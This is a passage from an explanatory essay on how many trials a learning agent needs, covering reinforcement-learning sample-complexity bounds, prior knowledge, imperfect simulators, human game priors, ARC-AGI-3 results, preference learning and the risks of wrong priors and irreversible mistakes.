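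The agent has no information about which combination is right, so it has to test each one as if it were a separate lever of a bandit. There are roughly S × A × H combinations. As in the bandit problem, the number of trials each one needs grows with the inverse square of the relative precision. Here that precision is ε/H, because the agent has to get within ε on a scale that runs up to H. Multiplying SAH by (H/ε)² gives SAH³/ε². If actions have the same effects at every step of the episode, the lower bound has H² in place of H³.

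Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an algorithm can reach this rate for every ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Take 1,000 situations, 10 actions and 20 steps, and let ε = 1, which is a twentieth of the most an episode can earn. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives

1,000 × 10 × 20³ / 1² = 80 million episodes.

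A robot that completed one episode every minute, day and night, would take about 150 years. Ten yes-or-no facts about a room are enough to distinguish 1,024 situations, so 1,000 is not a large number.

The formula is better at showing how the number of episodes grows than at predicting the number itself. The lower bound of Domingues and colleagues is low because it contains a factor of 1/3,456. Their theorem doesn't quite cover ε = 1 with 20 steps, but with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.05 it guarantees only that some problem of about this size needs at least around 100,000 episodes. The upper bound is too high because it contains a logarithm raised to the fifth power, which is roughly 40 million for these numbers, and much of that is probably slack in the proof. The number of episodes needed for the hardest problem lies between the two bounds, which are very far apart.

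Some algorithms also reach the best rate only after a very long run, whose length researchers call the *burn-in cost*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the first algorithm with the best long-run regret, UCBVI from 2017, has a second term of S²AH³/ε in its sample complexity. In the example this term is 80 billion episodes, a thousand times the main term. An algorithm from 2020 achieves the best regret only after about S⁶A⁴H²⁷ episodes, which is more than 10⁵⁷ in the example, while Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has no such threshold.

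A guarantee without burn-in can still allow the early episodes to go very badly. Apart from logarithms, the regret of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm after K episodes is at most the smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK. An agent's regret is HK if it earns nothing while the best policy earns the maximum in every episode. The square root is smaller only after SAH episodes, or 200,000 in the example, and until then the algorithm could earn nothing and still meet the guarantee. The lower bound has the same form, so no other algorithm could have a much better guarantee in the hardest cases.

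A household robot may never get to start afresh. For such endless tasks, Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, list a lower bound of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) on the number of bad steps, where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and γ the discount factor. With 1,000 situations, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 5 (again a twentieth of the maximum), the formula gives 400 million bad steps.

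Ji and Li's algorithm reaches the best possible regret after about SA/(1 − γ)¹³ steps, while an earlier one took S³A²/(1 − γ)⁴. The new algorithm needs far fewer steps in a game like tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, which has 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, arrangements but ends within 25 moves. For the robot with 1,000 situations and a long horizon, however, it needs 10³⁰ steps and the earlier one 10¹⁹. Which algorithm has the shorter burn-in therefore depends on how many situations the task has and how distant its horizon is.

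### Environments of any kind

The formulas so far assume a Markov decision process whose state the agent can see. A family doesn't fit that model well, because its reaction to a moved chair may depend on what the robot did last month, and no two days are exactly the same.

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) drops these assumptions and gives the agent a list of N candidate environments that includes the real one. The candidates can be of any kind, including environments whose response depends on everything the agent has done. In the simplest version, nothing happens by chance. The agent picks the candidate in which it could earn the most reward and follows the best policy for it. As soon as something happens that contradicts this candidate, the agent crosses off every candidate that failed to predict the event and picks again from those left.

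The agent can be contradicted at most N times, and only a limited stretch before each contradiction can be much worse than the best policy, since discounting makes the more distant future unimportant. Sunehag and Hutter show that the number of steps on which the agent is more than ε worse is at most

N · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is about 460 steps per candidate. The agent may never learn which candidate is real. If it believes in the wrong one and nothing ever contradicts that belief, it still gets exactly the reward it expected, which is at least as high as the reward it could expect under any other candidate on the list.

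When chance plays a part, a single unexpected result is no longer enough to rule out a candidate. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, therefore have the agent experiment wherever its candidates disagree. The agent finds the two remaining candidates, and the policy, for which the predicted rewards differ most. If they differ by more than ε/4, it follows that policy for a while and compares the reward it collects with both predictions. At least one of the two must be wrong by a noticeable amount on average. The agent drops a candidate once its accumulated errors are too large to explain by chance. If the remaining candidates roughly agree, it doesn't matter which of them is right, so the agent stops experimenting and acts on the first one on its list.

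The agent compares total rewards because it never sees the same history twice, so it can't gather statistics about each situation separately. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it acts badly on no more than about

N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²(N/(δε(1 − γ)))

steps. For a fixed precision, confidence and discount factor, the cost therefore grows roughly as N·log²N. They also describe a set of N environments that are effectively bandits with N levers, with a different lever slightly better in each. No agent can do well in all of these without a number of bad steps proportional to N, so only the logarithmic factors leave room for improvement.

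N doubles with each unknown yes-or-no fact about a household, so k unknown facts give N = 2ᵏ candidates, one for each combination of answers. Ten facts give 1,024 candidates, 20 give more than a million, and 30 give more than a billion. A robot in a new home could easily not know 30 things the family cares about.

If the robot can check each of 30 yes-or-no facts separately, it can find the right one of a billion candidates in 30 checks, because each check removes half of those remaining. It needs several times as many checks if the answers are unreliable. The number of experiments grows exponentially with the number of facts when the facts have a visible effect only in combination. For example, if a lock with 30 switches opens at only one setting, each failed attempt removes just one candidate. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be far too high when one experiment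 gives information about many candidates. This happens in ordinary Markov decision processes, where learning about one situation informs the robot about many candidates at once. Their bound still grows exponentially with the number of situations, although other methods need far fewer experiments.

A robot can probably learn most household customs separately. For example, it can find out whether guests take off their shoes without knowing how the family feels about the grandmother's chair. But some customs interact, as when a family wants visitors to be quiet only if the baby is asleep and the grandfather isn't telling a story.

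The list of candidates can be infinite if a finite number of groups cover it and any given policy earns nearly the same reward in every environment within a group. The number of groups then takes the place of N. Without some such condition, there may be no limit. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of the class of all possible environments, where every policy acts badly infinitely often in at least one environment. The class of all environments that a computer program could generate has no uniform bound either. Sunehag and Hutter cite an earlier proof that, with the usual discounting, no agent eventually acts optimally in all of them.

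A general-purpose AI therefore can't be designed to work in every conceivable world, at least not if it may make only a fixed number of mistakes. Its designers have to rule some worlds out, and the number of interactions it needs depends heavily on which ones they exclude.

The count of bad steps can also understate irreversible mistakes, because it compares the agent with the best policy still available to it. An agent that burns the house down on its first day may make only a few mistakes by this measure, since no policy would do any better afterwards. Lattimore and colleagues observe that in some classes of environments the agent with the lowest sample complexity would cause such a disaster as soon as it could, which they regard as a failure of the criterion.

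### The price of assuming nothing

Designers who don't want to make assumptions about the environment can limit the agent's choice of policies instead. In *agnostic* reinforcement learning, the agent has a fixed set of policies and has to come within ε of the best policy in that set, however good or bad it is. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, start from a known lower bound for this problem. If an episode earns between 0 and 1 in total and the set contains P policies, then for some sets the number of episodes is at least of the order of

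min{Aᴴ, P, SA}/ε².

Each quantity in the brackets corresponds to a way of learning that nearly achieves it. P corresponds to trying every policy in turn. Each policy is then one lever of a bandit, so the formula from Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 1,000 policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the agent needs about 2,100 episodes for each policy, or 2.1 million in all, however complicated the environment is. SA corresponds to learning what every action does in every situation, although the number of episodes this takes also includes a factor that depends on H.

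The factor Aᴴ comes from acting at random and then checking which policies would have made the same choices. A random action matches a given policy's choice once in A times, so a whole episode of H steps matches once in Aᴴ times. If there are too many policies to try and too many situations to learn about, no method can do better in general. With two actions and 20 steps, learning takes about a million episodes divided by ε², and ten more steps multiply that by 1,024. With ten actions and 20 steps, it takes 10²⁰ episodes divided by ε². A robot faces these numbers if it treats every new history as an unfamiliar situation and carries nothing over from one to the next.

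But some large sets of policies are easy to learn. Jia and colleagues describe one in which each policy presses a button in exactly one situation. With enough situations, the set can contain billions of policies, and the expression in the brackets comes to 2ᴴ. Yet in any one episode, a policy can only press the button at one of the H steps or not at all. The agent needs roughly H³/ε² episodes, which for 20 steps is 8,000/ε² instead of a million.

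Jia and colleagues generalize this into a measure they call *spanning capacity*, the largest number of different situation-action pairs that the policies in the set can together reach at any one step, in any environment without chance. For the button-pressing policies it is only H + 1. A low spanning capacity is enough to keep the number of interactions manageable if the agent has a simulator in which it can try any action in any situation it has already seen. It may not be enough if the agent has to start every episode from the beginning. Jia and colleagues construct a set of policies with low spanning capacity for which the number of live episodes needed grows faster than any polynomial. An agent can therefore need far more interactions in a live environment than in a perfect simulator of it.

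### Hard problems and ordinary ones

The lower bounds describe the hardest problem of a given size, and no hospital has rewards that depend on a single combination of moment, door and action. In *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues object that such bounds give the same number of interactions for easy and hard problems. Practical experience supports them. In the cooking game, each agent in the population learned to play well with copies of itself in at most 11 million steps per kitchen, although the kitchens have far more situations than the 1,000-situation example, for which the formula gives 1.6 billion steps.

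Theorists have responded with bounds that depend on the particular problem. In the bandit problem, suppose one way of waking patients is better than all the others by 0.5. The robot then only has to estimate each average to within 0.25, which takes about 48 patients per option, or 480 in all instead of 12,000. It doesn't know the gap beforehand, but it can keep checking the averages and drop each option once it is clearly worse than the best, which adds a moderate number of trials. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also proved lower bounds of this type, in which the number of trials for each inferior option grows with the inverse square of the gap between it and the best.

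For sequences of choices, Zhang and colleagues show that their algorithm automatically does better in favorable cases, such as when the environment is nearly deterministic. Its total regret is then about SAH², ignoring logarithmic factors, and no longer grows much with the number of episodes. In the example with 1,000 situations, that is 4 million points, as much as the agent would lose by failing completely in 200,000 episodes. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this part of the regret in general. Even if every action always has the same effect, an agent that starts with no knowledge still has to try each one to learn its effect.

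Rare events also increase the number of interactions needed. In an example from Narang and colleagues, two policies differ only in situations that seldom occur. In the hospital, suppose a patient faints in 2% of episodes and a fire alarm goes off in 1%. One policy responds correctly to fainting but not to alarms, and the other does the reverse. The robot can practice both emergencies in drills, but it can learn which happens more often, and so which policy is better, only from ordinary days. Narang and colleagues prove that this takes at least about 200 episodes at δ = 0.05.

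Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee for an earlier method requires at least 20,000 episodes in this case, while the main part of Narang and colleagues' new bound is about 600. Their bound also has a term that grows as 1/ε^(5/3) with an unspecified multiplier, so the actual saving may be much smaller.

Research on how many interactions a particular problem requires is less settled than the worst-case theory. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that never needs more interactions than the worst-case rate and sometimes needs far fewer, but notes that there was no general lower bound for particular problems. Without one, nobody can tell how close such algorithms are to the fewest interactions possible.

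Low regret also doesn't guarantee fast learning. An algorithm with the best worst-case regret can be converted into one that finds a good policy at the best worst-case rate. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, prove that the same is not true of performance on particular problems, and *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds no clear relationship between regret and sample complexity on such problems. An agent with low regret seldom takes actions that look bad, although trying them more often may be the quickest way to rule them out. The people around it therefore have fewer bad experiences each week, but the experiment can last longer.

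These bounds also don't help much in deciding beforehand whether to allow an experiment. The number of interactions needed depends on facts the experiment is meant to discover, such as the gap between the best option and the rest. A hospital that has to approve the robot's trial in advance can't tell whether it will involve several hundred patients or 12,000.

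## What prior knowledge is and how much it saves

A nurse who sees the robot's list of ten ways to wake a patient will cross some off at once, such as clapping next to the bed. If she leaves five, the robot learns in the same way as before but needs about 5,300 trials instead of 12,000, according to the formula from the bandit problem. Her cuts also spare patients the worst awakenings.

Prior knowledge is whatever an agent has before its first interaction that rules out hypotheses or makes some more likely than others. The nurse ruled options out, but a robot could use prior knowledge to weight them. Suppose it needs to know whether guests in a house take off their shoes, and each clue it finds, such as a row of shoes by the door, is twice as likely if they do as if they don't. Starting from even odds, the robot needs five clues to be more than 95% sure. If it starts from odds of nine to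 one, because it has read that most people in the region follow this custom, it needs only two.

### The forms it takes

Designers give an agent some prior knowledge just by deciding how it will divide up the world. If they model a hospital ward as a Markov decision process, they assume that nothing before the present state matters. This kind of prior knowledge is called structure. It's easy to overlook because it is in the design rather than in any data.

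A simulator contains knowledge of what actions lead to, and demonstrations show which actions are worth considering. Pretraining on text means training a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing before giving it any other task. Such pretraining covers far more subjects than a simulator or a set of demonstrations, but nobody can list everything the model has learned.

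An agent can also start with a learned representation, a way of describing situations that it acquired from earlier data. The representation determines which situations the agent treats as similar. If the agent treats borrowing a neighbor's ladder without asking as similar to borrowing his car without asking, one complaint about the ladder will also teach it something about the car.

Every learner has some prior knowledge. Suppose a household has 20 yes-or-no customs and a robot has learned 19 of them. Of the 2²⁰ possible households, two fit what it has learned, and they differ on the last custom. If the robot considers all households equally likely, it can't use the 19 customs it knows to predict the last one. To do better than chance, it needs an assumption, for example that people who are strict about shoes also tend to be strict about mealtimes. Learning from scratch, or *tabula rasa*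 learning, therefore means learning with little prior knowledge rather than none.

### Twenty customs, judged together or separately

The same household shows how much one assumption can save. Suppose the robot can follow or ignore each of the 20 customs, and every evening the family gives it a single score between 0 and 1 for the whole day. The robot has to choose among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bundles of behavior. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, as before, the formula requires about 3,510 trials per bundle, or 3.7 billion in all, which would take 10 million years at one trial a day.

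Now suppose that the family scores each custom separately, and that its opinion of the whole day is just the average of the 20 scores. The robot has to compare only two options for each custom. To be 95% sure of all 20 together, it can allow each comparison a failure probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which gives

(2/0.1²)·ln(4/0.0025) ≈ 1,476

judgments per option, or about 59,000 in all. The robot can collect 20 judgments a day, so it needs about eight years. That is still absurdly long for something the family could explain in an evening, but the number of judgments is about 62,000 times smaller than the number of trials in the first case.

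The saving depends on how many customs affect one another. In the table, customs interact only with others in the same group, and the family scores each group separately.

| Customs that interact | Options to compare | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 59,000 |
| Groups of 2 | 40 | 59,000 |
| Groups of 4 | 80 | 129,000 |
| Groups of 10 | 2,048 | 4.6 million |
| All 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.7 billion |

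Grouping the customs into pairs doesn't add options, because ten pairs with four combinations each also make 40. The number of options stays manageable for small groups, so the robot doesn't need to assume that every custom is independent of the others. But it needs to know which customs belong together.

A robot that wrongly believes two customs are separate may never discover its mistake. Suppose it can announce visitors, open the door to them, or both. The family rates its behavior 0.6 if it does neither, since someone always goes to the door anyway. It gets 0.9 for doing both, but only 0.2 if it lets visitors in unannounced or announces them and leaves them outside. If the robot starts by doing neither and tests one change at a time, its score will fall to 0.2 both times. It will go on doing neither, and repeating the same two tests will never reveal that doing both scores 0.9.

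### A simulator with one mistake

Prior knowledge in the form of a simulator can save an agent almost no real episodes in the worst case, even if the simulator is wrong about only one action in one situation, when the agent doesn't know which one. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) shows that the number of real episodes needed in that case still grows with the number of situations.

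Jiang's example is a grid where a row of barriers with one gate separates the agent from a reward. An episode ends when the agent hits a barrier or reaches the reward. The simulator is correct except that it shows a barrier where the gate is, so every plan the agent makes in it earns no reward. The agent has to try the barriers one by one in the real environment, just as it would without a simulator.

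Requiring a simulator to predict at least as much reward as the real environment offers does not rule out guesswork. A simulator that shows a gate in the wrong place can meet this requirement, and anyone could produce one by guessing where the gate is. When the agent goes there, it hits a barrier and corrects the simulator, which then shows no gate at all.

Jiang therefore proposes a stronger condition, which he calls "always optimistic". The best reward available in the simulator must still be at least as high as in the real environment, whichever of the simulator's mistakes are corrected. A simulator that shows the real gate and a few false ones meets this condition. The agent may waste some episodes on the false gates, but each failure removes one.

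The agent makes the best plan it can in the simulator and tries it in the real environment. If the plan earns about as much as the simulator predicted, the agent stops. Otherwise it repeats the plan until it has observed some action in it enough times, replaces that part of the simulator with what it observed, and plans again. Jiang shows that no algorithm can give a comparable guarantee if it has to do all its planning before its real trials.

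If total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1 and the simulator is wrong about X combinations of situation and action, the number of real episodes is at most about

X²H⁴/ε³,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of situations does not appear. If the simulator isn't always optimistic, the guarantee becomes weaker: the agent can count on nearly the best reward available in the least promising of the partly corrected simulators. In the barrier example that is zero.

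With one mistake, 20 steps and a precision of a twentieth of the maximum reward, the formula for learning with a simulator gives about 1.3 billion episodes. The corresponding formula for learning from scratch gives 80 million for 1,000 situations and 10 actions, so the simulator's guarantee is worse in that case. With a million situations, learning from scratch takes 80 billion episodes, while the simulator figure does not change. Both formulas are crude, but they suggest that a nearly correct simulator is most valuable when the environment is very large.

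A simulated household could easily fail Jiang's condition. If its programmers never imagined that a family might enjoy some activity, the simulated family won't enjoy it, and the robot will have no reason to suggest it.

### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

People learn many new games within minutes, and one explanation is that they recognize most of what is on the screen. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this by making things harder to recognize. In the game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The researchers didn't tell players the goal. They redrew the game in several ways but kept its layout and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

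| Version of the game | Minutes | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as deadly ice creams | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
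| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these cues removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing what keys and spikes are helped players a lot. Nearly everyone who played the original went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 did so when both were plain blocks. General beliefs mattered even more. Apart from the version with no cues at all, players did worst when they could no longer assume that anything that stands out is worth investigating. The next most useful belief was that things that look alike behave alike.

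Removing the cues made players take about 11 times as long and led to about 12 times as many deaths, although the game itself was no more dangerous. The increase in deaths matters most for an agent that learns where mistakes have real consequences. The true effect may be larger, because many people gave up on the hardest version and the researchers had to pay more to keep people playing.

Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a learning program on a smaller game that the program could manage. People finished the original version with about 3,000 key presses and a redrawn version with about 6,500. The program, which had a built-in preference for situations it couldn't predict, took about 4 million for either version. Two more basic methods, one of them a systematic search, were still far from finishing after 10 million steps.

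Removing most of the cues hardly changed the program's performance, but the program took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional neural network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image and so treats similar-looking things alike. Even this program, which was supposed to start from scratch, had some prior knowledge in its design.

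The comparison leaves out how people got their prior knowledge. A player who finishes in a minute has spent years seeing things fall and climbing stairs, and quite possibly playing other video games. Prior knowledge reduces the number of trials needed in the new environment, but somebody or something usually had to acquire it earlier.

### From millions of games to dozens of moves

The best-known systems that learned from scratch started with little prior knowledge and needed a great deal of practice. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, learned Atari games from the picture and the score. It had about 38 days of continuous play on each game, or 200 million frames, while DeepMind's human tester practiced for about two hours. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero did have some prior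 knowledge, because its designers had given it the rules, and so a perfect simulator of the game.

Learning from scratch now takes much less experience than it did then. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero reached a median score slightly above the human level on 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It learned a model of each game and used that model to plan.

The systems of 2026 that need the fewest moves in an unfamiliar game are language models, which have already learned from an enormous amount of text. The ARC Prize Foundation describes its test of this skill in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the keys or what counts as winning. The 25 public games have 183 levels in all, according to *Schema* (2026), and later levels combine what the player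 should have learned in earlier ones.

The designers tried to allow only knowledge that everyone has, such as that objects persist and collide, things fall, and some things pursue goals. They left out words, recognizable pictures, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that luck wouldn't be enough, aiming for random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they accepted some lucky wins on the easy opening levels.

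The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent scores

(h/a)²

for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. (In official tests the run ends at five times the human number.) Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last has five times the weight of the first. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count.

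The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Many games had six or more successful players, but the 100% figure doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. For each level, h is roughly the median among the players who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect h.

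When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language models scored almost nothing on the games reserved for testing them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%. About seven months earlier, a small network that learned during play which actions change the picture had won a preview competition with 12.58%. The competition used only three hidden games, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but general knowledge from text alone wasn't enough to do well.

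Part of the problem was how little the models could carry over from one move to the next. The harness, the software that connects a model to a game, determines this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which, The Decoder reports, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning and condensing older material instead of cutting it off. The same model then solved all six levels of one public game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

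The latest results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The increase within the Standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

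With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to still need far more exploration than people even once they could solve the games. Astra wrote itself notes about objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up as it went along.

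The run that scored 99.9% took few actions but was expensive. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 per game plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished. Using more computation to take fewer actions is a good trade for an agent that learns in somebody's home, because computation bothers the family much less than failed experiments do.

Even the near-zero scores from March may have understated what the models could do. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports a small comparison in which researchers rewrote five of the public games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level on these versions, while people needed 47. The text versions were not exact copies, and people may be worse at reading strings of symbols than at looking at pictures. Still, a model that had scored 0.40% on the original benchmark could explore efficiently when the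 games were in a form it was used to.

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out most of what makes human practices hard to learn. Its games always respond in the same way to the same action, have a definite way to win, and let the player restart a level after a mistake. The designers deliberately excluded cultural conventions, which a newcomer to a household needs to learn. The results show that an agent can learn unfamiliar mechanisms in a few dozen actions, so the enormous numbers from the worst-case theory don't predict how many trials a well-prepared agent needs. How many it would need to learn what a family objects to is still unknown from these results.

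### Whether built-in knowledge pays in the long run

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued against building researchers' own understanding into AI systems, because it helps at first and then holds the systems back. In his account, general methods that use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually won in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In Go, for example, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat an earlier version that had started from human games by 100 to 0.

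Critics reply that the winners also had a good deal of knowledge built in. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go and a search method people had designed for such games. The convolutional networks that won in computer vision contain the same assumption about similar-looking things that Dubey and colleagues found in their learning program.

ARC-AGI-3 provides evidence for both sides. Before its release, researchers built a harness around a few of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on the rest. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another. The hand-made knowledge helped only where it fitted the game, as Sutton's argument predicts. But the models that later did well on nearly all the games also had prior knowledge, which they had learned from human text by a general method on a huge scale.

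Much of the disagreement is about whether people should build the knowledge in or the system should learn it, and Sutton's examples support learning. They are weaker evidence that an agent should enter a new environment knowing little. AlphaGo Zero could do without human games because it could play millions of its own for the price of electricity. Computation gets cheaper every year, but a hospital can still test a way of waking its patients only once a day. Where trials are scarce, an agent needs to start with more knowledge, even if that knowledge is imperfect.

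### Fewer answers about what people want

Preference learning teaches an agent a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. A person looks at two short clips of the agent's behavior and picks the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to predict which behavior people prefer, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used about 700 comparisons for each of its simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each Atari game. About 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

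People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, while the agent took up to 50 million steps on the Atari games. Learning what people wanted therefore took little feedback compared with the practice needed to learn how to do it. That practice was harmless because it took place in a simulator. In a real kitchen, the same method would need few human answers, but the agent would break many plates while it learned.

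An agent should need fewer comparisons if it asks only about cases where it is unsure, which researchers call active querying. Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. This helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks it was worse than choosing pairs at random.

Prior knowledge from related tasks can save more. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained the predictor on earlier tasks and reported that new robot tasks then needed about a twentieth of the feedback. In 2025, Google researchers trained language models to recognize unsafe advertisements and reported better agreement with experts from fewer than 500 actively selected examples than from about 100,000 examples. But experts labeled the small set, while crowd workers labeled the large one, so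 some of the improvement probably came from better labels.

The Google figure comes from a task with a narrow set of answers. Even with the best choice of questions, the robot needs at least 20 answers to learn 20 unrelated yes-or-no customs, unless it already has some idea what the answers will be.

### Seeing likenesses as people do

A learned representation can supply prior knowledge by letting an answer about one action count for similar ones. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked whether an agent learns values faster and more safely if its judgments of which things are similar match people's. Their example is a robot that is scolded for stealing candy and should infer that it shouldn't try worse things either.

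The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride. Twenty people rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and 200 others judged how similar pairs of actions were. The agent then had 1,000 turns. On each turn it chose one of ten actions and received that action's average human rating with a small random error. It learned from 25 of the actions. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback. Any choice with a rating below 50 counted as bad.

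The agents differed only in which actions they treated as similar. These similarities came from 20 language models, whose agreement with people ranged from 0.06 to 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On actions they had not seen before, agents with more human-like similarities chose better actions (a correlation of 0.63 with the average rating) and made fewer bad choices (−0.69). The same pattern held for all but one of nine other qualities, including honesty and fairness. The exception was an action's difficulty, which probably depends more on who is doing it.

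The results are less clear for safety *during* learning, which matters more in a live environment. While learning about morality, agents with more human-like similarities got better ratings on average but made slightly more bad choices (0.14). The same happened with compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents chose more actions rated just below 50 and far fewer very bad ones. If so, they did less harm overall, which a simple count of bad choices doesn't show.

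A control experiment produced a much larger difference. An agent that used people's similarity judgments made 38 bad choices in 1,000 turns while learning about morality. Another agent, which treated actions as similar if their descriptions had about the same number of letters, made 594. On new actions, the numbers were 18 and 438.

This contrast probably reflects the harm of a bad representation more than the benefit of a good one. The random error in the ratings was only about one point, so an agent that treated all 25 actions as unrelated could have learned nearly everything by trying each once. The agent that compared actions by length did far worse than that because it kept applying what it learned to the wrong actions. In separate simulations, Wynn and colleagues also found that agents do worse with similarity judgments that agree too little with people's than with none at all.

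The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the agents learned the average of 20 people's opinions. A robot in a home has to learn what that family thinks, including where the family disagrees with the average. The task is also too easy for modern language models. When the researchers let nine of them choose actions directly, even the worst averaged fewer than three bad choices. These models had already been trained extensively on what people approve of, so they had little left to learn from the ratings.

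### When the prior is wrong

The harm a wrong prior does depends on how firmly the agent holds it. In the shoe example, a robot that starts with odds of nine to one *against* the truth needs eight clues instead of two. With odds of a million to one against, it still needs only 25. But if the robot has ruled out the truth completely, no number of clues will correct it, because doubling a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

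This assumes that the robot keeps getting clues whatever it believes. Usually an agent's beliefs affect what it does, and therefore what it sees. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' belief was reasonable, and because reaching the princess did end the game, nothing gave them reason to doubt it.

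The agent at the barriers and the robot at the front door each have a belief that makes the best option look worthless, and only trying that option would correct the belief. A prior can also go uncorrected because it makes an option look too dangerous to try.

Language models acquire many such beliefs in training. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes "premature exploitation", in which a model acts on its prior knowledge before exploring its surroundings. The researchers told models to explore three text-based environments, including a household and a science laboratory, freely for up to 100 steps, and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions each model found. Claude Opus 4.5 found about 90%, while Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, found only 29%.

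Training the small model to complete tasks raised its average success rate from 23% to 74%, but afterwards it found only 19% of what there was to find. Rewarding a model only for finishing tasks gives it no incentive to look for anything the current task doesn't require. A model trained this way performed much worse when objects were moved and actions had different requirements.

Ye and colleagues got better results by alternating this training with exploration practice, which rewarded the model for the share of important things it found. The small model's success rate rose to 77%, or nearly 80% if it could explore before receiving its task. But a second model did worse with notes from only ten steps of exploration than with no notes. The exploration reward also relied on a list of things to find, fixed beforehand for each environment. Nobody has such a list for a real household, and anyone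 who wrote one would be most likely to leave out the customs that nobody thought to tell the robot about.

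## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A robot that learns a family's customs by trial will get some of them wrong. It can usually recover by changing its behavior when someone complains, but no later good behavior can make up for burning the family's only photographs of the grandmother. Most of the theory of how agents learn assumes that they can recover from every mistake, which would make it safe for them to try everything.

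A trap is a situation from which an agent can never do well again. The diner who left without paying was in a trap once the owner barred him for good, because every later evening scored 0.

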